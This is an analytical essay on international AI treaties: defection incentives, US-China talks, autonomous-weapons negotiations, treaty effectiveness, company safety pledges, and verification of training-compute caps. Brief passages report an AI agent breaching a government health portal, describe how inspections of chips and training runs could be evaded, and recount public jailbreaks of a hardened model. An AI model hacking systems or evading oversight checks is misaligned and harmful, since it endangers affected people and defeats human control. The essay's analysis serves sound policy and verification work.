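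AI risk differs most from Barrett's simple model in what happens when one country breaks the rules. In the model, the benefits add up, so 99 of 100 countries provide 99 per cent of the protection. This is roughly true of greenhouse gases. But if any one AI developer could lose control of a system that harms everybody, a single defector could undo the work of all the other countries.

Suppose five countries host frontier developers. Each gains 5 if all of them hold back, and nothing if even one does not. Each still gives up 3.5 by holding back. A country no longer gains by free-riding, because its defection removes its own benefit too. But each country will hold back only if it thinks there is more than a 70 per cent chance (3.5/5) that all four others will do the same. If it treats their decisions as independent, it has to be more than 91 per cent sure of each one. Mistrust is then the main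 obstacle, and inspections would reduce it more than penalties would. If a country could also gain more than 1.5 by being the only one to build the system, it would have a reason to cheat even when it trusted the others.

Misuse is closer to the original model. A developer that stops criminals from using its models for hacking prevents some attacks even if its competitors do nothing. A coalition without the United States and China could therefore reduce misuse somewhat, but could do very little about a loss of control in a Chinese or American laboratory.

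### Minimum-participation clauses

A minimum-participation clause keeps a treaty from taking effect until enough states, or particular states, have ratified it, so the first to join don't have to restrain their developers while their rivals carry on. In the example with 100 countries, a clause requiring all of them to ratify would in theory produce the full gain, because no country would gain anything if even one refused.

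In practice, the others would be unlikely to let that happen. If one country refused, the remaining 99 could still get 95.5 each by going ahead, so they would probably rewrite the clause. The threat is more believable when one defecting country could undo the whole benefit, because the others then have no reason to go ahead without that country.

A treaty's entry-into-force clause determines which states can block it. The nuclear test-ban treaty requires ratification by 44 named states, so any one of them can prevent it from taking effect. The Kyoto Protocol on climate change instead required 55 ratifications, including industrialised countries that accounted for at least 55 per cent of that group's carbon dioxide emissions in 1990. It could therefore take effect without the United States once Russia ratified in 2004.

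An AI treaty could use shares of computing power in the same way. But because the United States has about three-quarters of that power, it could block any treaty that required more than 25 per cent of it to enter into force. China, with about 15 per cent, could block one that required more than 85 per cent. The Council of Europe convention's low threshold avoids both vetoes but lets the treaty enter into force without either country.

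### Trade and access to markets

The Montreal Protocol on ozone-destroying chemicals combined a minimum participation requirement with a trade penalty. To take effect, it needed at least 11 ratifications from countries that accounted for two-thirds of world consumption. Its members then had to stop trading the controlled chemicals with nonmembers. A country that stayed out lost suppliers and customers, and the loss grew with each new member. Members had their own reason to enforce the ban, because it discouraged factories from moving to countries without limits. By 2009 every UN member state had joined.

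Ozone was also an easier problem. The US government had estimated that cutting the chemicals would be worth more to the United States than it cost, even if no other country cut them. In the model's terms, *b* was larger than *c* for one of the biggest producers. The Trump administration does not see unilateral restraint in AI as a net benefit to the United States.

Members of an AI treaty could most obviously withhold chips from countries that don't join. Scholefield and colleagues' review of treaty proposals cites a description of computing power as "excludable", meaning that suppliers can deny access to it. American companies design most of the leading chips, a Taiwanese company makes them, and a single Dutch company sells the machines that produce the most advanced ones. If the governments of all three places took part, a country just starting to build large data centres would lose a lot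 by staying out.

It would be harder to move China this way, because the United States already restricts its access to chips. Those restrictions would give China a reason to join only if Washington offered to relax them in return. When the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, proposed an AI alert system to Chinese officials in September, he kept export controls out of the discussion, according to Stanciuc's *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (2026). AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reported that Bessent said on 20 November that Nvidia's H200 was still the most advanced chip Chinese buyers could get under licence, and that they had ordered few of them while China built its own industry.

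French President Emmanuel Macron wants to put pressure on companies instead of governments. In a video message to the Bridgetown summit in November, he argued that companies should have to agree to the principles of the Paris Call for access to markets, dpa-AFX reported. Suppose an American developer expects to earn €2 billion a year in Europe and would have to spend €500 million to meet the condition. It would have good reason to accept, whatever President Trump thought of global rules, and the US Senate would not have to vote.

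The American government could retaliate if Europe shut out American developers. Trump has threatened tariffs on countries whose digital rules he considers unfair to American companies. If the tariffs would cost Europe more than it expected to gain in safety, developers might not believe the threat to shut them out. Market access also gives governments little leverage over models that a company uses only internally, or over Chinese models that anyone can download. And the Paris Call's promises are loose, so a company could accept its principles and change very little. Governments would have to agree on a stricter text before market access could restrain the leading developers.

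### Starting with Washington and Beijing

The United States and China could also make an agreement between themselves and open it to others later. The 1963 treaty banning nuclear tests in the atmosphere, under water and in outer space is a good precedent. The United States, the Soviet Union and Britain finished negotiating it in less than two weeks, after years of earlier talks, and more than 100 countries signed within months. France and China refused, and France kept testing in the atmosphere until 1974 and China until 1980. The treaty still prevented a great deal of radioactive fallout, because the two superpowers had carried out most of the tests. Two holdouts might do much more damage to an AI agreement meant to prevent a loss of control.

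So far, the United States and China have agreed mainly to talk. Bessent proposed the alert system on 20 September 2026. Five days later, during Xi Jinping's visit to Washington, the two governments announced a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and a channel for reporting incidents. The White House called the dialogue the "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue", while the Chinese government called it the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue", according to ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026).

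VOA's *US, nine partners sign SI supply chain accord ahead of Trump-Xi meeting* (2026) reported that the incident channel was not yet working in mid-November and that the United States and China still relied on direct contact between senior officials. In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, said that for the channel to work, each government would first have to make its major AI companies report serious incidents. The two would then have to agree on how serious an incident must be before one warns the other.

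Triolo thought a likely trigger would be an AI agent breaking into computer systems in the other country. That concern is realistic, since Australia has reported that an OpenAI agent breached one of its government's health data portals. But officials can use a hotline between governments to pass on only what they know, and after an attack like the one on Hugging Face, an alert from Washington would have come too late.

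Bessent wanted the dialogue to go further, and said in a speech on 10 November that he expected the two countries to share methods for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Two weeks later, Gilad Abiri suggested in the Chinese business publication Caixin that the two countries next discuss what developers must do before releasing a system.

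Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. The next day Bessent said they had agreed that no major military operation should begin without human involvement. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* noted that no written statement released after the talks included this agreement. China's foreign ministry said both countries should keep AI under human control but mentioned no specific military limits, according to Centrum.cz's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus*. It is therefore unclear whether a commander would have to approve each strike or only the operation as a whole. Trump said some minimal safeguards would be good but that he and Xi had not discussed definitions, according to iDNES.cz's *Americký prezident Donald Trump se svým čínským protějškem Si Ťin-pchingem hovořil*.

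The Taiwanese newspaper United Daily News reported that the second round of the AI dialogue would take place on 27 November, counting a September session chaired by Bessent and Vice Premier He Lifeng as the first. As of early December, neither government appears to have published any results from a November round. Trump and Xi were due to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December.

Chris McGuire, a former official at the US National Security Council, thinks September's modest results may be close to the most the US-China relationship allows. In his view, China is behind but close enough to believe it can catch up. That gives both countries a reason to keep competing.

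The two governments also disagree about what should follow. Asked whether the dialogue would be a sufficient framework for global AI governance, a Chinese spokesperson said that the UN should remain the main channel, according to Xinhua's *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue* (2026). Trump rejects global regulation, and in the week of the Shenzhen meeting his government announced a declaration on AI supply chains with nine partners that did not include China. An agreement that others could join later would have to suit both China, which prefers the UN, and the United States, which doesn't want the UN involved. Sharing warnings is a more promising start than limiting development, because it takes little effort and helps both countries even if nobody else takes part.

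### Autonomous weapons as a test of consensus

Talks on autonomous weapons are an example of negotiations that include all the major military powers but give every country a veto. These weapons select and attack targets without a person approving the strike. States have discussed them since 2014 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty whose 128 parties decide by consensus. Renata Dwan, a senior fellow at the UN Foundation, told Mark Leon Goldberg that the discussion grew out of a human-rights expert's report in 2013. The convention already has protocols on mines, incendiary weapons and blinding lasers, so a protocol on autonomous weapons would fit its design.

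Supporters of binding rules had some reason for optimism before the convention's review conference in November 2026. A group of government experts had reached consensus on elements of a possible agreement, but not on whether it should be binding (News, *Why is the world struggling to regulate 'killer robots'?*, 2026). In September, more than 70 states said they were ready to begin treaty negotiations (Future of Life Institute, *Government leaders call for treaty negotiations on autonomous weapons*, 2026). In October, 163 states in a UN General Assembly committee backed a call to negotiate an instrument.

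Before the conference began, Brazil, Austria, Belgium, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed negotiations on a binding text. Binding rules had wide support, but the United States, Russia and Israel opposed the plan, according to Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement*. In Geneva, Russian procedural objections led to the cancellation of some formal sessions, diplomats told reporters. Delegates then argued over a few words until after 4 a.m. on Saturday, InfoCom reported.

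They finally agreed that experts would spend two years "elaborating" an instrument. The experts will also recommend whether to make it a binding protocol, according to News' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026). Guterres had wanted governments to conclude a binding treaty by the end of 2026. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the result a "significant achievement" because a binding treaty was still possible. The International Committee of the Red Cross thought the conference had missed an opportunity.

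Nakamitsu has a point, because the experts now have to develop an instrument rather than hold another general discussion. But any of the 128 parties can still refuse it in 2028. The consensus rule has kept Russia and the United States in the talks, but it has also let them hold back everyone else. A global AI convention negotiated under the same rule would probably be even slower, since it would affect the US armed forces and one of the country's most valuable industries.

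China's role is less clear. The press accounts name the United States, Russia and Israel as the main opponents of binding rules, and the Associated Press reported that activists blamed Russia for much of the obstruction. China's support would therefore not have been enough to secure binding rules.

### Treaties without the major powers

Some observers and former military officials now say that governments should be ready to negotiate on autonomous weapons outside the 1980 Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, whose parties decide by consensus. The landmine treaty came about this way. In 1996 the convention's parties agreed to restrict landmines but not to ban them. Canada then invited willing governments to negotiate a full ban. They adopted it in September 1997, and it took effect 18 months later without the United States, Russia or China.

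Members of the landmine treaty have destroyed more than 50 million stockpiled mines, and the legal trade in them has almost disappeared. The United States never joined, but it almost entirely stopped using these mines for many years. This suggests that a treaty can influence a powerful country that hasn't joined by making a weapon disreputable.

But the refusal of the major powers to join eventually hurt the treaty. Finland, Poland, Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania left it between December 2025 and February 2026 because they feared an attack by Russia, which had never accepted the ban. Members of an AI treaty could likewise decide that restraint was too dangerous if a hostile country outside it developed much more capable systems.

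The nuclear-ban treaty is a less encouraging precedent. In 2017, 122 states voted for it at a UN conference that did not need consensus, and it entered into force in January 2021. None of the nine nuclear-armed states has joined, and there is no sign that any of them has reduced its arsenal because of the treaty. Supporters hope that it will gradually make nuclear weapons less acceptable, but this is hard to measure.

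A ban on autonomous weapons could resemble the landmine treaty, because many countries can build or buy armed drones, so members would be giving up weapons they might otherwise use. A cap on frontier training without the United States and China would be closer to the nuclear ban, because most members would have no frontier training to limit. A coalition without those two countries would do better to regulate what its members control, such as the models their hospitals, banks and armies use and the chip-making equipment their companies export.

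## Whether binding duties achieve more than voluntary ones

Making a duty binding does not guarantee compliance, because governments sometimes ignore treaties they have ratified, and companies sometimes keep promises that no law requires. Whether an AI duty should be binding therefore depends on how much binding rules have changed behavior elsewhere and whether anyone could detect violations.

### What studies of treaties have found

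Hoffman, Baral and colleagues (2022), in *International treaties have mostly failed to produce their intended effects*, gathered the quantitative research on whether treaties work. They went through 24,096 records and found 224 studies, according to Hoffman's account in Democracy Without Borders' *Most existing international treaties do not work, study concludes*. They combined the results of the 82 higher-quality studies.

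Those studies measured outcomes as different as child labour and pollution. To compare them, the team converted each result into a Z-statistic, the estimated effect divided by its standard error (a measure of the estimate's uncertainty). A value above about 2 is unlikely to be due to chance.

According to *Most Existing International Treaties Do Not Work*, a summary for policymakers by Poirier and Hoffman, treaties on trade and finance consistently had their intended effects. Those on the environment, human rights, humanitarian crises, maritime matters and security had no measurable effect overall, and some may have done harm. The summary singles out the UN Convention on the Rights of the Child, which the research linked to worse human-rights practices and more child labour. Poirier and Hoffman suspect that repressive governments join such treaties for the diplomatic credit and face few consequences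 for breaking them.

The review also compared treaties outside trade and finance that had procedures for complaints, oversight, transparency or enforcement. Only enforcement, such as financial penalties or expulsion from a treaty's institutions, was associated with better results. Treaties negotiated in large forums also tended to do worse, though the evidence for this was only suggestive. The Council of Europe convention relies on oversight and reporting, has no penalties, and was negotiated by 57 states and the EU. The review's findings alone suggest that it will achieve little.

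The effects were largest around signature, much smaller for ratification and absent for entry into force. But governments often change their laws before they ratify, as Switzerland plans to, and a study that measures effects only from ratification will miss those changes. The results therefore seem too weak to show that the convention's 21 signatures have already achieved most of what it ever will.

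Another limit of the review is that its Z-statistics measure how clearly an effect differs from zero, not how large it is. A treaty that cuts a harm by 1 per cent with a standard error of 0.25 has a Z-statistic of 4, while one that cuts a harm by 20 per cent with a standard error of 10 has a Z-statistic of only 2. The review also left out treaties between two countries, so it doesn't cover the American-Soviet arms agreements, which are probably the closest precedents for a deal between the United States and China.

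A deeper problem is that countries choose which treaties to join. Chaudoin, Hays and Hicks (2016), in *Do We Really Know the WTO Cures Cancer?*, tested how badly this can mislead researchers. They took 94 statistical analyses from 16 studies of matters with little connection to trade, such as torture and literacy, and added one variable, membership of the World Trade Organization or its predecessor. Membership seemed to matter in 34 per cent of the analyses, compared with the roughly 10 per cent expected by chance. By the same methods, joining a treaty on trade in endangered species appeared to cut infant mortality by 8.1 per cent.

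This experiment weakens the review's one positive finding, that trade treaties work, because countries that were already opening their economies were the most likely to join them. It does little to support other treaties. Governments that intend to comply usually join first, which makes a treaty look more effective than it is, yet Hoffman and colleagues still found no effect. Human-rights treaties may be an exception, if repressive governments join them for show.

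Later work on environmental organisations is a little more encouraging. Böhmelt (2026), in *Stronger institutional performance correlates with ecological effectiveness*, studied six of them between 2008 and 2018. As they got better at meeting their own objectives, fine-particle pollution fell in the countries where they worked. But pollution differed by only about 3 per cent between the worst and best performance.

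None of this compares a treaty with a voluntary text on the same subject, which is the choice governments face on AI. The World Health Organization has used both, which allows a rough comparison. Its voluntary code on recruiting health workers from abroad seems to have changed little. *Empirically evaluating the WHO global code of practice* draws on responses from informed people in four rich countries four years after the code was adopted. Most of them reported no significant policy change as a direct result of the code.

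The organisation's binding convention on tobacco has been more useful. Its members added a protocol on smuggling, and Uruguay relied on the convention when it defended its tobacco rules before an international tribunal, according to *The WHO FCTC's lessons for addressing the commercial determinants of health*. The comparison is imperfect, since rich countries benefit from hiring foreign nurses and the campaign against tobacco was unusually strong. But Uruguay's case suggests that a treaty can be useful even without penalties. If a small country restricted a powerful foreign AI developer and the developer sued, the country could cite its duty under the treaty.

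### What companies did with their pledges

In May 2024, sixteen companies made the Seoul commitments on frontier AI, and four joined later. They promised to publish safety frameworks with risk thresholds before the next summit, in France in early 2025, as the law firm Freshfields noted. At the deadline, the watchdog group The Midas Project (2025) found that most of the original sixteen had not fully kept the promise.

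Publishing a safety policy was the easiest promise to check. By December 2025, ten months after the deadline, twelve of the twenty companies had done so, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). METR's index, *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, listed six signatories, including Mistral, that had published no framework. IBM had only summarised its existing practices, and Samsung had published a framework for AI on its devices.

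The twelve companies that published frameworks include those whose compliance matters most, such as OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic, Meta and xAI. None of the three Chinese signatories had published one, according to *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025). The United States is unlikely to accept limits on American companies in return for pledges that Chinese companies have not kept.

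Companies were no more open about their tests under an earlier set of promises, made to the White House in 2023. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025) scored sixteen companies on their public conduct. Twelve got credit for advancing safety research, which most of them had commercial reasons to do anyway, but only five got credit for reporting safety evaluations. The study recommends clearer definitions and some means of public verification.

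The Seoul promise to hold back a model whose risks are too high is harder to check, because nobody can tell whether a company means it until stopping becomes expensive. Anthropic had pledged in its policy to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards, but dropped that pledge in a version that took effect on 24 February 2026. Semafor reported that the company wanted to avoid slowing its development and would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors.

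Anthropic's reasoning has some merit, because a company that pauses while its rivals carry on loses its position and may do little to reduce the danger. But the episode shows how easily a company can withdraw a voluntary promise once keeping it becomes a disadvantage. If the duty had been in a statute, Anthropic would have had to persuade legislators to change it, and the same duty would have applied to its competitors.

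Voluntary texts have been more successful as drafts for later laws. The definition of an AI system in the OECD's non-binding 2019 recommendation on AI is now part of the Council of Europe convention, and the EU AI Act uses almost the same words. The European Commission's first draft of the Act had instead relied on a list of programming techniques. With a shared definition, companies don't have to work out twice whether their software counts as AI.

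However, governments give up very little by adopting a definition. California's SB 53, a 2025 law on frontier AI, is a stronger example because it turned part of the Seoul pledge into a duty. The largest developers must publish a safety framework, follow it and report critical incidents to the state. The law still lets each company choose its own thresholds.

### What inspectors could check

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a working paper without formal peer review, divides verification into two jobs. Inspectors must confirm that the AI work a country declares is what the country claims it is, and that the country has declared all of it. The five most often proposed checks vary in how much they help with these jobs.

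| Check | What it can show | What it misses | Usable today? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip locations | Whether declared chips are where their owner says | Undeclared chips, and what any chip is computing | Yes, through visits; remote checks are less secure |
| Large data centres | That a site exists, and roughly how much power it uses | Small sites, and the work going on inside | Yes, as supporting evidence |
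| Declared training runs | Whether a run used the code, data and computation claimed | Runs that nobody declared | Not reliably against a state that wants to cheat |
| Independent evaluations | Whether a model has the abilities tested for | Other abilities | Yes, if the developer gives access |
| Incident reports | Failures that someone noticed | Unnoticed or concealed failures | Yes |

According to *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025), inspectors could immediately start visiting data centres, counting chips and installing cameras. The obstacle is political, because governments would have to let foreign inspectors in. Less intrusively, each chip could answer electronic queries using a secret key stored inside it. No signal travels faster than light, so a chip that replies within 5 milliseconds must be within 750 kilometres of the computer that sent the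 query. But if someone extracts the key, another device could answer in the chip's place.

Satellites and electricity records can reveal a very large data centre, but a low limit on training compute would also apply to small ones. A chip that can perform 10^15 operations a second, and manages 40 per cent of that during training, performs about 3 × 10^21 operations in 90 days. Completing a training run of 10^26 FLOP in that time would take about 32,000 such chips. A run of 10^24 FLOP would take about 320, which might draw half a megawatt and fit in one room.

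Baker and colleagues designed their methods for projects that use thousands of chips for months, but the caps of 10^24 FLOP in Miotti's and MIRI's drafts would require checks on much smaller projects. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* similarly concludes that inspectors might have to monitor relatively small data centres, because once large training runs are illegal, anyone who attempts one will probably spread the work out.

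To check a declared training run, inspectors could repeat parts of it. The developer saves copies of the model at regular intervals, and the inspectors pick some intervals at random, rerun them on a computer both sides trust, and see whether they get the same result. If the developer has misreported a share *f* of the intervals and the inspectors rerun *k* of them, they will miss the deception with a probability of about

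(1 − f)^k.

If 5 per cent of the intervals are misreported and inspectors rerun 60 at random, the chance that they miss every false one is 0.95^60, or just under 5 per cent. In a run of 10,000 intervals, they would repeat less than 1 per cent of the work. Power meters could then help them check that the declared runs account for everything the data centre did. The calculation assumes that a false interval always fails the test, and researchers have not yet solved the problem of code and data designed to mislead the test.

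Baker and colleagues describe six layers of verification, each of which might eventually be enough on its own. One uses security features inside the chips, and two use attached devices that record either data passing between chips or physical signs such as power use. Baker and colleagues expect that a determined state could evade all three until much more research has been done. The other layers are whistleblower programmes, interviews with staff and ordinary spying. Governments could use these much sooner, but how well they work depends on how many people know about a violation and how loyal those people are. Spying also does little for a country like Uruguay, which would have to trust another government's account of what its agencies had found.

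Independent evaluations have a practical weakness in addition to the scientific ones that Scholefield and colleagues described. Testers can digitally fingerprint the model file they examined, but proving that a distant data centre is running that file unaltered again depends on the unfinished chip technology. Incident reports need no new technology, but the Hugging Face attack showed that a victim may notice a failure before the developer does. A reporting duty that also covers victims would be more likely to catch failures that a developer overlooks.

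### Nuclear and chemical inspections

The inspectors who enforce the nuclear and chemical weapons treaties have had the same difficulty with undeclared activity. Under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, states without nuclear weapons declare their nuclear material, and the International Atomic Energy Agency checks their accounts with measurements, seals and cameras. For plutonium, it aims to detect the loss of 8 kilograms, roughly enough for a bomb. After the 1991 Gulf War, inspectors learned that Iraq had run a secret weapons programme alongside the declared sites they had been visiting. The agency responded with an additional protocol that gives inspectors access to more places and lets them take environmental samples, but only in states that accept it.

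Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, any member can demand an inspection anywhere on another member's territory, and the accused government has no right to refuse. But no government is known to have used this power, and a US law lets the president refuse such inspections on national-security grounds. Syria joined the convention in 2013 and gave up about 1,300 tonnes of declared chemicals, but the convention's investigators later concluded that its air force had used chemical weapons again.

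Even so, imperfect inspection seems much better than none. The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 has no inspectors, and the Soviet Union ran a huge secret weapons programme while it was a member, as Boris Yeltsin later admitted.

The Chemical Weapons Convention is a better model for an AI treaty than the NPT in one important respect, because it applies the same rules to all its members. The United States and China both accept routine inspections under it, but the NPT exempts them and the other three recognised nuclear powers from the inspections it requires of other members. An AI treaty would have to inspect the United States and China above all. Sales records from the few suppliers of the most advanced chips would help its inspectors. But a secret training run leaves no trace comparable to the particles that inspectors can find years after secret nuclear work.

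### Leaving a treaty, and revising one

A government is more likely to accept a strict duty if it can leave the treaty, but an easy exit makes the duty less reassuring to everyone else. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) surveys treaties that handle this trade-off in very different ways. The table shows a selection of them and adds the Council of Europe convention.

| Treaty | Duration | Notice of withdrawal | What happened |
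|---|---|---|---|
| Washington Naval Treaty (1922) | At least until the end of 1936 | Two years | Japan gave notice in 1934, and the limits ended in 1936 |
| NPT (1968) | 25 years at first, later unlimited | Three months | North Korea announced its withdrawal in 2003; many members don't recognise it |
| Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty (1972) | Unlimited | Six months | The United States withdrew in 2002 |
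| New START (2010) | Ten years, plus up to five | Three months | Russia suspended its participation in 2023, and the treaty expired in 2026 |
| Paris Agreement (2015) | Unlimited | One year, after the first three years | The United States has left twice |
| Council of Europe AI convention (2024) | Unlimited | About three months | Not yet in force |

(Finke gives the NPT's notice period as six months, but Article X of that treaty sets three.)

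None of the surveyed treaties defines success or lifts its restrictions once members achieve it. This matters more for a cap on AI training than for a ban on nerve gas, because most people who propose a cap want to raise it when developers can build more powerful systems safely.

Finke's paper, written for a workshop in July 2026, tries to fill that gap. It assumes that the NATO countries and China have agreed to limit the computation used to train any one model. In this scenario, some country outside the agreement has a smaller but real ability to develop frontier AI, and members have no technical means of stopping one another, so they comply mainly to protect their reputations. Finke judges possible conditions for raising the cap mainly by how accurately they track the danger, but also by how much freedom they leave governments, how easily members could verify them, and whether earlier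 treaties had used them successfully.

A fixed expiry date is easy to verify, but it doesn't depend on whether the danger has passed, and developers could spend the final year preparing for the cap to end. Members could instead end the cap after a period without serious AI incidents. Finke points out that someone who wanted to keep the cap could cause incidents on purpose, and that a quiet period under a cap is weak evidence of what would happen without one.

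Progress in safety research would be the most accurate condition for raising the cap, but it is hard to define. Members might require a capable model that attackers cannot trick into giving harmful answers. Finke describes a model that testers attacked for 3,000 hours without anyone defeating it on all ten test cases. When its developers opened the challenge to the public, several people defeated it on all ten within five days. A treaty body that had relied on the first result would have raised the cap too soon.

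Finke therefore recommends starting the cap without a final answer. It would last five years, during which a new organisation would propose conditions for relaxing it. If members could not agree on the conditions, they could extend the cap by two years or let it end. In extraordinary circumstances, a member could withdraw with four months' notice. The fastest frontier data centre so far took about that long to build, so members would have time to respond if an outsider began building one.

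The plan sensibly allows for how little anyone knows today, but if members disagree after five years and cannot agree on an extension, the cap lapses. The government most eager to resume training can therefore end the cap by refusing to agree. The opposite default would let the most cautious government keep the cap indefinitely, so fewer states would join. Four months' notice of withdrawal also gives little protection against a member that already owns large data centres for running existing models, because it could start a banned training run the day after it left.

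A cap that stays in force also needs regular revision to keep up with better algorithms. If the computation needed for a given ability halves every *h* months and members take *t* months to change the cap, it will be too high by a factor of

2^(t/h).

If *h* is 12, a two-month delay makes the cap about 12 per cent too high, and a one-year delay makes it twice as high as it should be. The Chemical Weapons Convention has a simplified procedure for updating its lists of chemicals. Even so, new controls on the family of nerve agents used in the Salisbury attack of March 2018 took effect 27 months after the attack. The same delay would make the AI cap almost five times as high as it should be.

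National regulators can act faster. The EU AI Act lets the European Commission change the computation threshold without a new law, and Scholefield and colleagues note that President Biden's executive order and a vetoed California bill also let officials make revisions. Treaty drafters could give a technical body the same power within agreed limits. They could also have the treaty lower the cap each year unless the body suspends the reduction, so that the cuts would continue even if members failed to agree.

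### Duties that could bind now

A duty is ready for a binding treaty if outsiders can check compliance with existing methods and the duty is still worth keeping when another country cheats. Several duties on frontier developers meet both conditions. Governments could require developers to publish and follow a safety framework, report serious incidents by a deadline, protect whistleblowers and let independent evaluators examine models before release. They could also require the owners of large data centres to register their chips and accept visits. A country that enforced these rules would be somewhat safer even if its rivals did nothing, and companies already do some of this voluntarily.

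The findings on enforcement suggest that a treaty should include penalties from the start. Fines on companies under national law would be the easiest to agree on, but Hoffman and colleagues studied penalties on countries, so their results support such fines only indirectly. The treaty could also penalize members that never pass the necessary laws, for example by suspending their vote in its institutions.

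A cap on training among rival powers does not yet pass either test, because inspectors could miss a small, dispersed project, and a government that kept the cap while another broke it might be worse off than if it had never joined. Rules that require proof of which model a data centre is running depend on the same unfinished verification technology. Baker and colleagues found a plausible way to address every problem they identified, but governments and companies still have to build and test the equipment. A treaty could usefully commit members to paying for that work.

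Countries have agreed to arms control without perfect verification. In 1972 neither the United States nor the Soviet Union would admit the other's inspectors, so they limited missile launchers rather than warheads because satellites could count only the launchers. An early AI agreement could likewise apply only to the largest training runs. It would miss a project with 320 chips in one room but have a reasonable chance of detecting one with 32,000.

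## Who would decide, and to whom they would answer

Democratic AI policy can mean protecting elections and public debate from AI, or making those who build and govern AI answer to the public. A government can do either without the other. For example, it could ban fake videos of candidates but let a ministry enforce the ban with no right of appeal, or it could make every developer defend its safety tests before parliament but do nothing about fake videos.

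A developer or an agency is accountable if it must justify its decisions to someone who can impose consequences, such as a court, a parliament or the voters. The proposals differ considerably in how much accountability they provide.

| Proposal | Protecting elections and public debate | Making builders and regulators answer |
|---|---|---|
| Council of Europe convention | Article 5 covers both | Independent national oversight and complaint rights; each state decides how far they reach companies |
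| CIGI framework | Possible protocol on extremely persuasive AI | Possible protocols on concentrated power and on collective decisions |
| Red-lines campaign | One example is a ban on AI that impersonates humans without disclosure | Developers would answer to national regulators, with a technical body checking compliance |
| Conditional AI Safety Treaty | Nothing specific | Developers would answer to safety institutes |
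| Miotti's cap and the MIRI agreement | Nothing specific | Developers would answer to governments; Miotti's draft protects whistleblowers |
| Paris Call | Nothing specific | Developers promise to disclose known risks, and governments to protect whistleblowers |

The treaties written for extreme risks mostly make developers answer to experts and officials, and rely on voters to hold those officials to account. Voters cannot do this in a country without free elections.

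### Who was in the room in Strasbourg

Governments wrote the Council of Europe convention themselves, with votes for the organisation's 46 member states, and the EU and 11 non-member states took part without a vote. The 57 states have about 1.5 billion people, or 18 per cent of the world's population, by the UN's estimates for 2025. Of the 11 non-members listed by CAIDP, five were Latin American and none were African. Also absent were China, India and Russia, which the Council of Europe had expelled weeks before the first session. Hoxtell counts 68 representatives of civil society, universities and industry who could attend the plenary meetings.

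Outside groups such as the International Chamber of Commerce could not attend the meetings where governments wrote the text. In September 2022 the United States, supported by Canada and the UK, proposed a drafting group made up only of potential parties to the treaty. Accounts differ on whether the committee approved this. The Council of Europe's *Meeting Report* (2023) treats the proposal as a decision the committee had taken. The chamber's *Third Meeting of the Committee on Artificial Intelligence* (2023) claims that the minutes recorded an approval the committee never formally gave, though the chamber was not a neutral witness because it had been shut out of the drafting. Statewatch's *Council of Europe Convention on Artificial Intelligence* repeats an allegation by Euractiv's anonymous sources that the United States had put pressure on the secretariat.

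In January 2023 the committee decided to keep observer organisations out of the drafting group. Six organisations, including AlgorithmWatch, Fair Trials and the Istanbul Bar Association, had asked to join the group or at least to watch it. Four member states supported closer observation, but the UK and the EU suggested keeping the rule, and according to ICC the other countries all agreed. The Council of Europe's *List of Decisions* (2023) shows that the committee admitted four more observer organisations at the same meeting, though they could not enter the drafting group either. The United States had a seat in the group despite having no vote in the Council of Europe, a contrast that CAIDP found troubling in *The CoE Convention on AI*.

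The negotiators had reasons for keeping observers out of the drafting sessions. Schneider, the chair, pointed out that campaigners, academics and companies had helped with the preparatory work between 2019 and 2021, and argued that a process could be open without every meeting being open. He proposed holding a plenary before and after each drafting session and sending observers the new text, with reasons for the changes, within a few days. Officials told Hoxtell that a states-only group would work faster and speak more freely, because countries' positions had been leaking. This is a fair point about bargaining, since a diplomat is less likely to suggest a compromise if it will appear in the press as the government's position.

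Merve Hickok, Marc Rotenberg and Karine Caunes argued in Verfassungsblog's *The Council of Europe Creates a Black Box for AI Policy* (2023) that closed drafting contradicted the committee's own terms of reference. They thought the Council of Europe had copied the approach of its cybercrime talks, which they linked to the urgency after the attacks of 11 September 2001. That explanation is doubtful, since work on the cybercrime treaty began in 1997 and its drafters had largely finished by the summer of 2001. Their comparison with the update of the Council's data-protection treaty is stronger, because civil society took part in those talks and governments still agreed on a text.

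In practice, observers had less opportunity to contribute than the procedure suggested. They could not show the drafting group's confidential papers to their own members, and the deadlines were short. Campaigners often repeated their written comments aloud in the plenary so that someone would acknowledge them. They did win the duty to assess risks in Article 16 and some wording in the explanatory report. Open negotiations would probably have produced the same bargains over companies and national security, because governments had fixed their positions for domestic reasons. But the public would have known which government wanted which exemption while there was still time to object.

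Hoxtell calls the treaty's democratic record mixed. He criticises the secrecy, the exclusion from drafting and the thin representation of the global South, which he says left a "legitimacy gap". He mentions in its favour the drafts that observers received, the published explanatory report, and the chance that the Conference of the Parties will be more open. The Conference's openness will remain uncertain until the first Parties write its rules.

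### How a global body could vote

Under consensus, any government can block agreement, as the autonomous-weapons talks have shown. The UN General Assembly instead gives each state one vote and decides important questions by two-thirds of the members present and voting, which is 129 votes if all 193 members vote.

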